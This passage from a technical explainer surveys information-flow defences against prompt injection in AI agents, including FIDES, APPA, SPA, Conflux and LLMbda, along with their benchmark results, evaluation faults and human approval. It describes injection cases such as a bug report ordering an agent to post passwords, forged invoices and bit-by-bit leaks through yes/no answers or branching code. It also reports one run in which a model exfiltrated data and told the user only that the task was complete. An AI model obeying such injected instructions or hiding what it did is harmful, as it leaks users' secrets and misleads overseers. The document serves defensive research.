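1. The software labels the user's request and the developer's instructions as trusted and public.
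2. The model requests the mail. The software labels the text of a stranger's email as untrusted and lists the sender and recipients as its readers.
3. The software adds the mail to the model's context, which is everything the model has read so far, and joins the mail's label to the context's label.
4. The model requests an email to Priya. The software gives the request and all its arguments the label of the whole context.
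5. The software checks these labels against the policy. If they pass, the tool runs, and its result gets the join of the labels on the request, the arguments and any data the tool read.

The fourth step is deliberately conservative. FIDES assumes that every word in the context influenced the model's output, because nobody can reliably trace which ones did. Costa and colleagues note that other researchers have tried to identify the messages that mattered and regenerate the answer from those alone. This can justify a less restrictive label, but FIDES doesn't rely on it.

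FIDES has two main policies:

- **Consequential actions:** a tool call with significant effects may run only if the request and all its arguments are trusted. With ℓ₀ as the request's integrity label and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ as those of its arguments, the condition is ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** a tool call may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. With *R* as the set of recipients and *S* as the set of permitted readers, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*.

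Under the confidentiality policy alone, an attacker could still trick the agent into sending an email, but only one the recipient was already allowed to read. The first policy alone would let the agent release a secret, provided it had read nothing untrusted that might have prompted the release. Security researchers call this restriction robust declassification. The policies cover only direct flows of data, so an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

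In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with an instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. Even if the model is completely fooled and opens the file, the software labels the contents private, and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the comment fails. An instruction to overwrite a file would also fail, because the file-writing tool cannot run once the agent has read untrusted text.

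### Why a simple agent soon locks itself out

The basic planner fails at the task above even if nobody attacks it. If one of this morning's emails came from a stranger, the context is untrusted from the third step onwards. The first policy then blocks consequential actions, including sending emails, so the agent can no longer tell Priya when the review starts.

Reading something trustworthy afterwards doesn't help, because a join never makes a label less strict. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that, in a similar system, once a call fails because the context is too untrusted or has too few permitted readers, no further reading can unblock it. With *u* possible readers and *t* levels of trust, a label can become stricter at most *u* + *t* − 1 times, but an agent may be useless long before it reaches that limit. In the sales example, two emails were enough to leave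 Alex as the only permitted reader.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem "label explosion", where every piece of data eventually has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Labelling parts of the context separately could help, but someone has to decide where to divide it, and the model may mix the parts anyway. Better evidence about sources could also justify less restrictive labels, for example if a tool's maker has signed its documentation.

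### Hiding data only when it would change the label

FIDES avoids much of this by storing some tool results in variables, as the dual-model pattern does. Unlike that pattern, it hides a value only if showing it to the planner would make the context's label stricter. In a list of bank transactions, the planner might see the dates and amounts, which the bank generates, while the descriptions, which the senders write, become variables. If the context is already untrusted, hiding more untrusted text wouldn't help, so FIDES shows it.

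If the user asks to send a colleague the three newest emails on Slack, the planner puts the name of the variable holding the emails in the message field, and the software fills in the text. The decision to send the message stays trusted, although its text is untrusted. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. If the user wants a summary instead, a quarantined model writes it, and the summary inherits the emails' label.

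Sometimes the planner needs to know what is in a variable before it can choose the next step. It can open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label and the agent is locked out again. FIDES therefore builds on Willison's exception for fixed categories and lets the planner ask the quarantined model for an answer of a limited type. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, and free text has no such limit. FIDES orders these types just as it orders the other labels:

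yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

The type becomes part of the label, so an answer might be labelled untrusted, public and yes/no. A policy can accept that answer where it would reject untrusted free text, because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. FIDES enforces the type with constrained decoding, in which software restricts a model's output to a given format. This guarantees the answer's format, but the answer may still be wrong.

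### A meeting request

Costa and colleagues apply this to a user who asks an agent to read the three newest emails and, if one contains a request for a meeting, add it to the calendar. The basic planner has to read the emails to find out, after which it can't create the event. In FIDES, the calls look roughly like this:

```
emails  = read_emails(number=3)
found   = ask_quarantined("Is there a meeting request?", emails, type="yes/no")
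inspect(found)
details = ask_quarantined("Extract the event details", emails, type="event")
set_event(details)
```

The planner receives only the "yes" from the third line before it writes the last two. If an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but its first answer can only be yes or no. The attacker can make the agent create a meeting that nobody wanted or miss a real one, but can't add a forwarding step.

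Strictly speaking, this plan breaks the policy for consequential actions in two places. The "yes" came from untrusted emails, so once the planner has seen it, the context is no longer fully trusted. Costa and colleagues would allow this exception because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. The event details are also untrusted, so a rule that requires trusted arguments would block the last line. Without that rule, an attacker could use an email to set the event's time and title, and perhaps the guest list. This risk may be acceptable for a calendar, but with a payment tool, the same plan would let an attacker choose the account number.

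### The 2025 experiment

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. They paired each user task with every attack in the same environment and averaged the results over five runs. The attack text told the agent which tools to call. GPT-4o was both the planner and the quarantined model.

Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and acting on the text inside. A purely model-based defence, in which GPT-4o chose the tools it needed before it started and lost access to the rest, let 20 injections through, about as many as FIDES without checks.

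The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, including results for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Suite | GPT-4o: basic, no checks | GPT-4o: basic, checks | GPT-4o: FIDES, checks | o1: basic, checks | o1: FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
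| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

With GPT-4o, the checks cut the basic planner's average completion rate across the four suites from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50%, recovering only about a fifth of the loss. With o1, FIDES had a larger advantage over the basic planner, 61% to 44%.

FIDES did worse than the basic planner on travel tasks. Many of these tasks used tools that the policy allowed even after the agent had read untrusted hotel reviews, because no secrets were at risk. The basic planner could read the reviews directly, while FIDES had to handle them through variables, which GPT-4o often used incorrectly. Using o1 instead closed most of the gap.

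In banking and Slack, the content of the data could change the agent's next step in more than 40% of the tasks. For instance, a user might ask the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. Costa and colleagues count most failures on such tasks as intended, because the policy is supposed to stop a payment that an untrusted file requested. That is reasonable for security, but the agent still hasn't done what the user asked.

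Some of the successes were lucky. In one banking task, the user wants the password changed if the account shows a suspicious transaction. The planner never opened the variables that hid the transaction descriptions. It treated one transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the planner had read only trusted fields, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

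### Newer models

GPT-4o and o1 are now old. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FIDES, repeated the AgentDojo tasks with models up to GPT-5. They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair to label checks because it required the protected agents to finish alone but ignored the approvals that an unprotected agent would need in practice. They therefore made the unprotected agent ask a person before every consequential action, while the protected agents had to ask only when a tool call failed the policy.

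| Agent with GPT-5 | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia, a new agent, gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid calls that would fail. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means the data is treated as trusted from then on. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

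These results are good evidence that labels can reduce interruptions and that they help more with a stronger model. They are not new evidence of security on AgentDojo, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that every attack would fail instead of running the attacks. They did run attacks on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted Prudentia. However, the only user tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, neither of which requires the planner to read untrusted text.

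The extra steps also make tasks more expensive. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much in FIDES as in the basic planner with checks, and 3.8 to 10.3 times as much in Prudentia. The highest average cost was only about six cents per task.

A stricter design had a much worse trade-off. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a system that writes its whole plan in advance and checks the labels on the arguments as well as on the decision to act. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, four of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded without the checks and none with them, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of the runs ended before the agent had done anything, usually because the plan would have passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Preventing four attacks is hard to justify at that loss of function, though a bank might accept it if each attack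 could empty an account.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested the version of FIDES in Agent Framework with three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They wrote the policies themselves and compared two FIDES configurations with their own system, APPA. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, attacks on FIDES succeeded at most 3.3% of the time under normal instructions. When the instructions encouraged agents to do what they read in the data, the rate rose to 5.0–30.8%. On their own benchmark of office tasks, the rate was 26–35%. No attack succeeded against APPA.

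These failures don't contradict the guarantee. In one configuration, the policy didn't cover text going from the agent's stored memory to the user, and attacks on that path succeeded in 103 of 150 runs under the encouraging instructions. The office tasks also had requirements that the FIDES policies didn't express, such as sending something exactly once or getting another department's approval first. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern these configurations. Microsoft's engineers might have written better policies, but most companies that install FIDES will also have to write theirs without those engineers.

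One of the office tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single call. Before the call, the agent has read nothing secret, so a check of the current labels would allow it, and a check after the call would come too late to stop the email. APPA instead calculates the label the context would have after the tool read the ledger, and uses that label to decide whether to allow the email.

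### Labels chosen from the attacks

AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. If any attack put text in the body of an email, for example, they treated every email body as untrusted. No attack could therefore arrive through a field labelled trusted. The zero in their results shows that the checks worked when the labels were right, but it doesn't measure how often a developer would get the labels right.

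This method was meant to give a clear baseline, but it may have made FIDES less useful than it could be. A mail server can often authenticate the sender's address, so a real system might trust an email from the user's manager. In the test, such an email got the same label as one from a stranger.

Developers of real products have to label tools without knowing what attacks will come. If they forget to label a tool, Agent Framework treats its results as trusted and public. This default lets the agent keep working, but neither policy restricts what it does with that tool's data. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

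Simple rules can also assign the wrong label. An optional setting in GitHub's connector for AI agents labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This would label the malicious bug report as untrusted, since anyone can file one in a public repository. But if an employee copied that report into a private repository, its text would be labelled as trusted.

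Labels can also disappear between tasks. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. Suppose an agent saves the account number from a forged invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. The agent may then retrieve the number from memory without its label. Girrens and Wang prevent this by storing each result with its label and restoring both.

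Costa and colleagues also tested a looser policy than the one they defined. For consequential actions, it checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments. A payment could therefore pass even if its account number came from a forged invoice, as long as the planner had never seen the invoice's text. FIDES can enforce the stricter rule, but the results for SPA suggest that this would block many more legitimate tasks. The attacks were instructions to call particular tools, so they were a poor test of this gap.

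The test version also left out constrained decoding, because few AgentDojo tasks needed it. The numbers therefore don't show how well FIDES would handle the meeting request.

### Attacks that never adapt

The attack texts in these AgentDojo tests were fixed in advance. This matters less for label checks than for a trained model, since rewording an untrusted email can't make it trusted. But an attacker who knows the policy can look for harmful actions it permits, such as putting a false account number in a payment the user requested, and tests with fixed texts don't include that search.

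*AutoDojo* rewrites an injection for each agent and defence, using only whether the last attempt succeeded. Many defences that looked strong against fixed injections did worse against these attacks. Attack success rates rose most when the user left some of the details, or the choice of action, to content that an attacker could influence. A strict label policy is also hardest to maintain for these tasks.

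Defences that enforce policies have had very little adaptive testing. *guardscope* (2026) found only one published example, in which Progent withstood an attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. That test used a single attack template, so it is weak evidence about Progent and no evidence about FIDES.

With newer models, the fixed attacks often fail even without a policy to block them. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with the policies switched off, and all 105 attacks failed. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because leading models resisted its attacks without any defence. When this happens, the results show a defence's drawbacks but not how well it stops attacks, as with AgentDyn.

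In response, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, added its own scenarios to AgentDojo and developed new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute. It concluded that shared tests like AgentDojo need to keep expanding.

Completion rates under attack can also be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack text has replaced the bill's details. No agent could finish that task, however good its defence. Completion rates from runs without attacks are therefore a better guide to how much a defence reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks.

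### Silent failures in the test software

The software that runs a benchmark can also be wrong without any visible sign. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a prompt-injection benchmark that the paper doesn't name and found four faults, all of which produced believable numbers.

| Fault | Figure with the fault | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software failed to insert the attack text | 43 attacks run | 4 attacks delivered |
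| Any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a successful attack | 21.7% attack success | 1.2% |
| Missing files and model errors counted as mistakes by the defence | 10.3% false rejections | 6.7% |
| Software kept no record of individual runs | Nobody could check the results | – |

The first fault came from a text field that described where the attack should go. The software recognised only four exact descriptions and ignored all others. It still ran the scenarios with unrecognised descriptions and counted them as attacks.

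The second fault affected tasks in which the user and the attacker needed the same tool. Suppose the user asks the agent to look up some suppliers in a database, and the attacker has hidden an instruction to look up their bank details. An agent that did only the user's task would still use the database, so the software would record a successful attack. Shaw scored the same 258 runs again by what the agent had asked the tool to do, and found that the original method had scored 53 of them wrongly.

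Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, previously had an attack success rate of 62.8% on the benchmark. With the faults corrected, the rate was zero, even though the model had read the attack text in 41 of the 43 scenarios. One attack in 43 succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, which sent out the data and told the user only that the task was complete.

One clue to the third fault was that the benchmark reported many false rejections for an agent with no defence, which had nothing that could reject a call. Shaw's replacement software won't start if it can't place the attack text or if the user's task is impossible in the simulated environment. It also saves every tool call with its arguments, so other researchers can rescore the runs.

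This audit was done by one researcher and covered a single benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. Shaw calculates that 43 attacks are too few to compare defences reliably, since detecting even a drop in attack success from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per defence. The audit doesn't show that AgentDojo has the same four faults, but Costa and colleagues found a similar one when they reviewed AgentDojo's results by hand. In one Slack attack, AgentDojo recorded a success as soon as the agent tried to invite the attacker, even if the policy blocked the invitation. With the checks on, AgentDojo reported three successful attacks on FIDES, but none had actually succeeded.

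A fault like the first one could also make a defence look perfect, because an attack that never reaches the model can't succeed. In the 2025 experiment, there is some evidence that the attacks did reach the model, since they succeeded 152 times against the basic planner without checks. The evidence is much weaker for the SPA test, because only four of its 949 attacks worked even without the checks.

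## What proofs about data flow cover and leave out

Unlike a benchmark, a proof can cover every possible input, but it guarantees only the specific property proved, and only when its assumptions hold. For systems that label data, that property is often narrower than a guarantee that no secret leaks.

### Secrets revealed by the agent's choices

Suppose Maria asks an assistant to read her latest test result and book an appointment with a cancer specialist if the result is positive, or a routine check-up if it isn't. The assistant has a separate booking tool for each. Both tools send the same contact card to an outside booking company, which is allowed to see the card but not the result. A check on the card's label allows either call. The company never receives the result, but it can work it out from which tool the assistant used.

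Costa and colleagues prove that label checks like those in FIDES can guarantee explicit secrecy, which means that secret data is never copied to a public place. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, proposed this property to pin down what tracking direct flows of data achieves. To state it, take one fixed sequence of tool calls and write *g* for its effect on the stored data. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ when two sets of data look the same to an outsider. Explicit secrecy requires that

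if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

Booking the specialist sends the same card whatever the result is, so that sequence meets the condition, and so does booking the check-up. The leak comes from the difference between the two sequences, and the definition doesn't require comparing them.

Noninterference is stronger. It requires that what an outsider sees, including which tools the agent calls, be the same whatever the secret is. Maria's request can't satisfy this, because she wants the booking to depend on her result.

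Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. In effect, once a tool might have read a secret, the agent could no longer use any tool whose effects an outsider might see. After reading Maria's result, the assistant couldn't order her lunch, because that decision might depend on what it had read.

Refusals can also reveal secrets. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker asks an agent to clean up a mixture of real and invented records, and identifies the real ones because the agent refuses to delete them.

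### Twenty yes-or-no answers

A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, but twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to find any six-digit passcode. The first question could be whether the code is at least 500,000, and each later question would halve the remaining range.

In FIDES, a policy can accept an untrusted or secret answer because it is only a yes or a no. When the software combines two yes-or-no labels, the result is still a yes-or-no label, so it doesn't show whether the planner has received one answer or twenty. A developer who relies on this exception would have to count the answers separately.

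Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a similar problem in CaMeL. CaMeL's interpreter checks labels, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter retries failed attempts. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit of information about it. The loop doesn't track these leaks, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

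They also found a leak within a single run. The program below works in the same way as their example:

```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "yes")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is high or low. CaMeL never marks `rich` as secret because it raises a variable's label only on a branch that it runs.

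Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. An attacker couldn't insert these lines into a CaMeL plan, because the planner writes its program before anything reads untrusted text. But the example shows that CaMeL's labels wouldn't prevent the leak if the planner itself wrote a harmful program. SPA avoids the problem by checking its whole plan in advance and applying the secret label to both branches, whichever one runs.

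Timing can leak information too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* cites work that recovered encryption keys from timing differences of less than a millisecond, and recommends making successful and failed branches take the same steps and the same time. Costa and colleagues do not model timing or the length of network packets, and the proofs for Conflux and APPA also exclude timing.

### What the LLMbda proof guarantees

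LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. A program in LLMbda can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model returns. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. Garby and colleagues proved the language's guarantees in Lean, in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The agent written in LLMbda completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on.

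Suppose a program runs twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. By the main theorem, someone who sees only the public results can't tell the runs apart, except by whether they finish. Because models choose their words partly at random, the theorem applies to the probabilities of the results rather than to single results. If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, the two sets of probabilities can differ by at most the average, 3%, on a standard measure of distance. If the program always finishes, the probabilities are identical.

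The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a hijacked model writes during a run. To make this possible, LLMbda stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. This rule would stop the bank program at `tmp = False`. An outsider might notice the stop and conclude that the balance was high, which is the one leak the theorem permits. The agent's retry loop also runs inside LLMbda, so a new attempt can't begin with clean labels as it can in CaMeL. But if a program outside LLMbda restarted the agent, the leaked bits could add up again.

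| What reveals Maria's result | Explicit secrecy | LLMbda's theorem | Full noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copies it into a form | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| The agent picks a clinic because of it | Allows | Prevents | Prevents |
| The program stops because of it | Allows | Allows | Prevents |
| The program takes longer because of it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

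LLMbda would therefore refuse Maria's booking unless the developer made an exception for it.

The theorem protects a real agent only if developers label every data source correctly and put a check on every tool that could do harm. The proof also assumes that all data sources are inside the program. This was true in Garby and colleagues' tests, where the bank account and files were simulations written in LLMbda, but a real bank or mail server would be outside. A further theorem shows that the interpreter behaves as the mathematics describes, provided the model's answers follow fixed probabilities for each conversation. This interpreter is also the program that calls the model, so the proof applies directly to the code that runs.

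### Permission from everyone who influenced an action

Conflux protects against a different failure, in which someone uses an agent to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose allowing an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take it. The permissions come from the organisation's existing access rules, so nobody has to write a separate policy for the agent.

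In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava's request determines the tool and the customer, while Ben's report supplies only the status. Both people still influence the update, so both need permission to make it.

Suppose Ava may update records and issue refunds, while Ben may update records and close support tickets. After reading the report, the agent has only the permissions they share:

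{update, refund} ∩ {update, close} = {update}

The agent can make the update that Ava requested. If Ben has hidden a refund instruction in the report, the refund will fail because Ben can't issue one himself, even if no software recognises the instruction as an attack. But if Ben were a contractor with no right to edit records, Ava's request would fail too, even if his report were accurate. If Ben can edit records but reports a false status, the agent will record the false status.

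The theorem says that no covered action runs if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it. It relies on five assumptions:

1. **Mediation:** every covered action goes through the check, and runs only if the check allows it.
2. **Accurate provenance:** the system records everyone whose information affected the action, including anyone who affected the choice of tool or recipient.
3. **Conformance:** the running software applies the rule as written.
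4. **Binding:** the action that runs is exactly the one that passed the check, and the software checks current permissions again immediately before running it.
5. **A known, non-empty record:** the system knows who influenced the action, and there is at least one such person. Otherwise an empty record would pass, since there would be nobody to check.

With these in place, the proof is short:

people who influenced the action ⊆ people on record ⊆ people with permission

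The first step follows from accurate provenance, and the second follows from the check. Almost all the difficulty is in the assumptions, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt regard accurate provenance as the most contestable of them.

Ordinary copying can make provenance records incomplete. For example, Ava might paste a stranger's text into a new document, and the system might list only Ava as its author. The theorem therefore requires each document's record to include everyone who wrote the material it draws on, which is hard to ensure when people can retype or paste text.

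The record can also leave out someone who influenced the outcome, even when every author it lists is correct. Suppose an attacker controls the gateway that delivers messages to the agent. Ava writes that a case can be closed and Ben objects, but the attacker drops Ben's message. The agent closes the case, and the record names only Ava, although the attacker determined the outcome by choosing which messages to deliver. For the theorem to hold, the record would have to name the attacker too. The same would presumably apply to anyone who controls which documents a search tool returns.

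Even with perfect provenance, the theorem doesn't cover messages, leaks through the agent's choices, or the values in a permitted action, such as the amount of a payment. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish any task. The evidence so far is mostly mathematical, because the benchmark runs tested only reading data, not actions with outside effects.

### Why restrictions accumulate

Because a language model mixes everything in its context, every output inherits the restrictions of every input, which leads to label explosion. Conflux has the same problem, since each new author can only reduce the agent's permissions. If the agent reads an email from someone with no permissions at the company, it can no longer take any covered action.

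The order in which an agent reads documents and acts can affect which actions it may take. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a task with two actions, each based on one person's document, where neither person may take the other's action. An agent that reads both documents first can take neither action. To take both, it would have to do the second in a separate branch that had never read the first document. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say it could finish the first action before reading the second document, but under their own rule the first author would still be on record when the agent attempted the second action, so that action would be blocked. If one action needs both documents, no order works.

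*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research that might justify lighter labels. Researchers could measure how much information an output carries about each input, remove or alter an input to see whether the agent's actions change, or trace an input's influence inside the model. The first two would probably give estimates rather than guarantees, because a sentence that has no effect in a thousand trials might still change the agent's behaviour in a rare situation, and an attacker would look for that situation. Tracing would require an explanation of the model accurate enough to stand in for it, which is still an open problem.

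### Who may make an exception

Until then, useful agents need exceptions. Declassification releases particular secret data, and endorsement treats particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify releases by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system and when. In the earlier example of the quarterly sales, Priya could let Alex's agent tell Marco something about the figures within limits like these:

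| Question | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| What may the agent release? | Totals, but no figure for a single region |
| Who may authorise it? | Priya |
| Where may it happen? | Only in the reporting tool |
| When may it happen? | After the board has seen the figures |

Sabelfeld and Sands also ask whether an attacker could use the release mechanism to extract more information than intended. Here, Marco could request the total for all regions and then the total for all but one. Each answer obeys the rule, but subtracting the second from the first gives him the figure for a single region.

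Endorsement carries a similar risk. In Garby and colleagues' agent, the planning model can write endorsements into its program before it sees any untrusted data. Endorsement raised the number of banking runs completed, out of 48, from 30 to 36 for Qwen3.7-plus and from 26 to 31 for MiMo-v2.5. With endorsement on, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the replaced contents and made the payment.

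Most of the 1,296 runs were weak tests of the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never include, and a fixed plan generally stops such attacks without labels. The other 47 combinations are a better test. Each was run three times on each of three models, and the agent resisted the attack in 421 of those 423 runs.

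Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data can't expose a secret, even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Endorsing the wrong data can send Maria's money to the wrong account, but it can't make her test result public. However, the language doesn't prevent a careless planner from endorsing everything.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a policy has to authorise each exception and that checks must continue afterwards. A digital signature can show who wrote a document, but the document could still be wrong or harmful. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, a content classifier can veto a data flow or refer it for a decision but never approve it, so a classifier's mistake can block useful work but can't grant a permission.

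### Recovering from a blocked call

APPA treats a blocked call as something an agent may be able to recover from. Kravchenko and colleagues prove, within their model of APPA, that further reading can't unblock a call whose context is too untrusted or too secret. When APPA refuses a call, it therefore searches the options that the organisation has registered and tells the agent which of them would help:

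- **A missing step:** if a refund requires an identity check first, the agent can complete the check and try again.
- **A ruling:** someone with authority approves this exact call once. The approval doesn't change any labels and can't be used for another call.
- **A sanitizer:** trusted software produces a cleaned version of the data, for example with the passwords removed.
- **A cast:** trusted software assigns a label to data from a tool that nobody has labelled, up to a limit set in advance.
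- **A child branch:** a temporary copy of the agent reads the risky data, so the main agent doesn't have to.

Suppose a support agent needs information from a public page of bug reports and must then update an internal database. If it read the page itself, it would no longer be allowed to update the database. Instead, it starts a child branch that may return only a ticket number, a severity level from a fixed list, and the name of a component. The child reads the page, returns the three values, and is then discarded along with everything it read.

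The main agent's label stays clean only if the organisation has decided to trust values in that format. An instruction hidden on the page can't reach the main agent as text, but it could still make the child report a minor bug as critical. Discarding the child doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Rulings can come from fixed rules, a person or another language model. Each authority has a written mandate that limits what it can approve. If the authority is a model, an attacker may be able to fool it, but only into approving calls within its mandate.

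Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes, 1,320 of them using APPA with its checks on. No attack succeeded in those 1,320, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the benchmark and the instructions. On the office tasks, agents completed 88–90% with the checks and 90–92.5% without them, but without them 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded.

Removing recovery options while keeping the checks made the system far less useful but no less secure. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion of the office tasks dropped from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in either case.

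The 1,320 episodes without a successful attack are weaker evidence than they seem, because they repeat only 44 different tasks, 20 of them written by APPA's designers. APPA also did worse on tasks involving stored memory. Under ordinary instructions, it completed 71 of 150 of these runs, while the FIDES configuration that left the path from memory to the user unchecked completed all 150.

### Results kept from one request to the next

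If SPA's check finds a forbidden flow in a plan, the request fails and the planner can't try again. Girrens and Wang chose this because a planner that could keep revising its plan after each rejection might eventually find a harmful version that passes.

SPA's main contribution is protecting agents that keep information between requests, such as the one that reads a forged invoice on Monday and is asked to pay it on Tuesday. The stored invoice details keep their labels. On Tuesday, the planner receives only the format of those details and a description, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". It can include the details in the plan without reading them, so an instruction hidden in the invoice never reaches the planner.

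To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests. They again used GPT-5.4 nano.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| No label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The planner could evidently find what it needed from the descriptions alone. The label checks did much more harm, rejecting about 45% of runs.

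The attack figures provide little evidence about security across requests, because the attack text was designed to work as soon as the agent read it and seldom tested whether an instruction could stay inactive until a later request. The 0.2% includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

On Tuesday, SPA would refuse to pay the forged invoice because the account number is untrusted. It would refuse a genuine invoice for the same reason. Girrens and Wang suggest allowing untrusted data to be endorsed, or marked as trusted, after an explicit check. Here, the check could compare the account number with the supplier's details in the company's own records. If the supplier is new and has no record, someone has to decide whether to trust the number.

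## Approval by a person or a classifier

If an invoice comes from a supplier with no record, software can hold the payment but can't verify that the account number is genuine. A policy can return "ask" for such a payment. The harness then pauses the tool call, shows someone a description of it, and runs or refuses it according to the answer. The pause is deterministic because the same payment always triggers the same question, but the decision may vary between people, or from day to day for the same person.

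In a system with data-flow labels, fixed checks decide when the software must request a person's approval, so an attacker can't prevent the request. But Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to manipulate the information the person sees. They suggest displaying the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change, and leave the design of that screen to future work.

An accurate description of a command can omit its most important effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a program called "tool". The program also replaced a source file with a single comment. In a second task, a requested database update also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic check allowed both commands because each was exactly what the user had asked for. The paper's system runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approver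 a short report of what it does. In the second task, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough reason to block the command. A trial run would help less with an email or a payment, whose effects occur outside the sandbox.

### What a high approval rate shows

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%.

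A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those 10 and approve the other 99%, while someone who always clicked "approve" would approve 100%.

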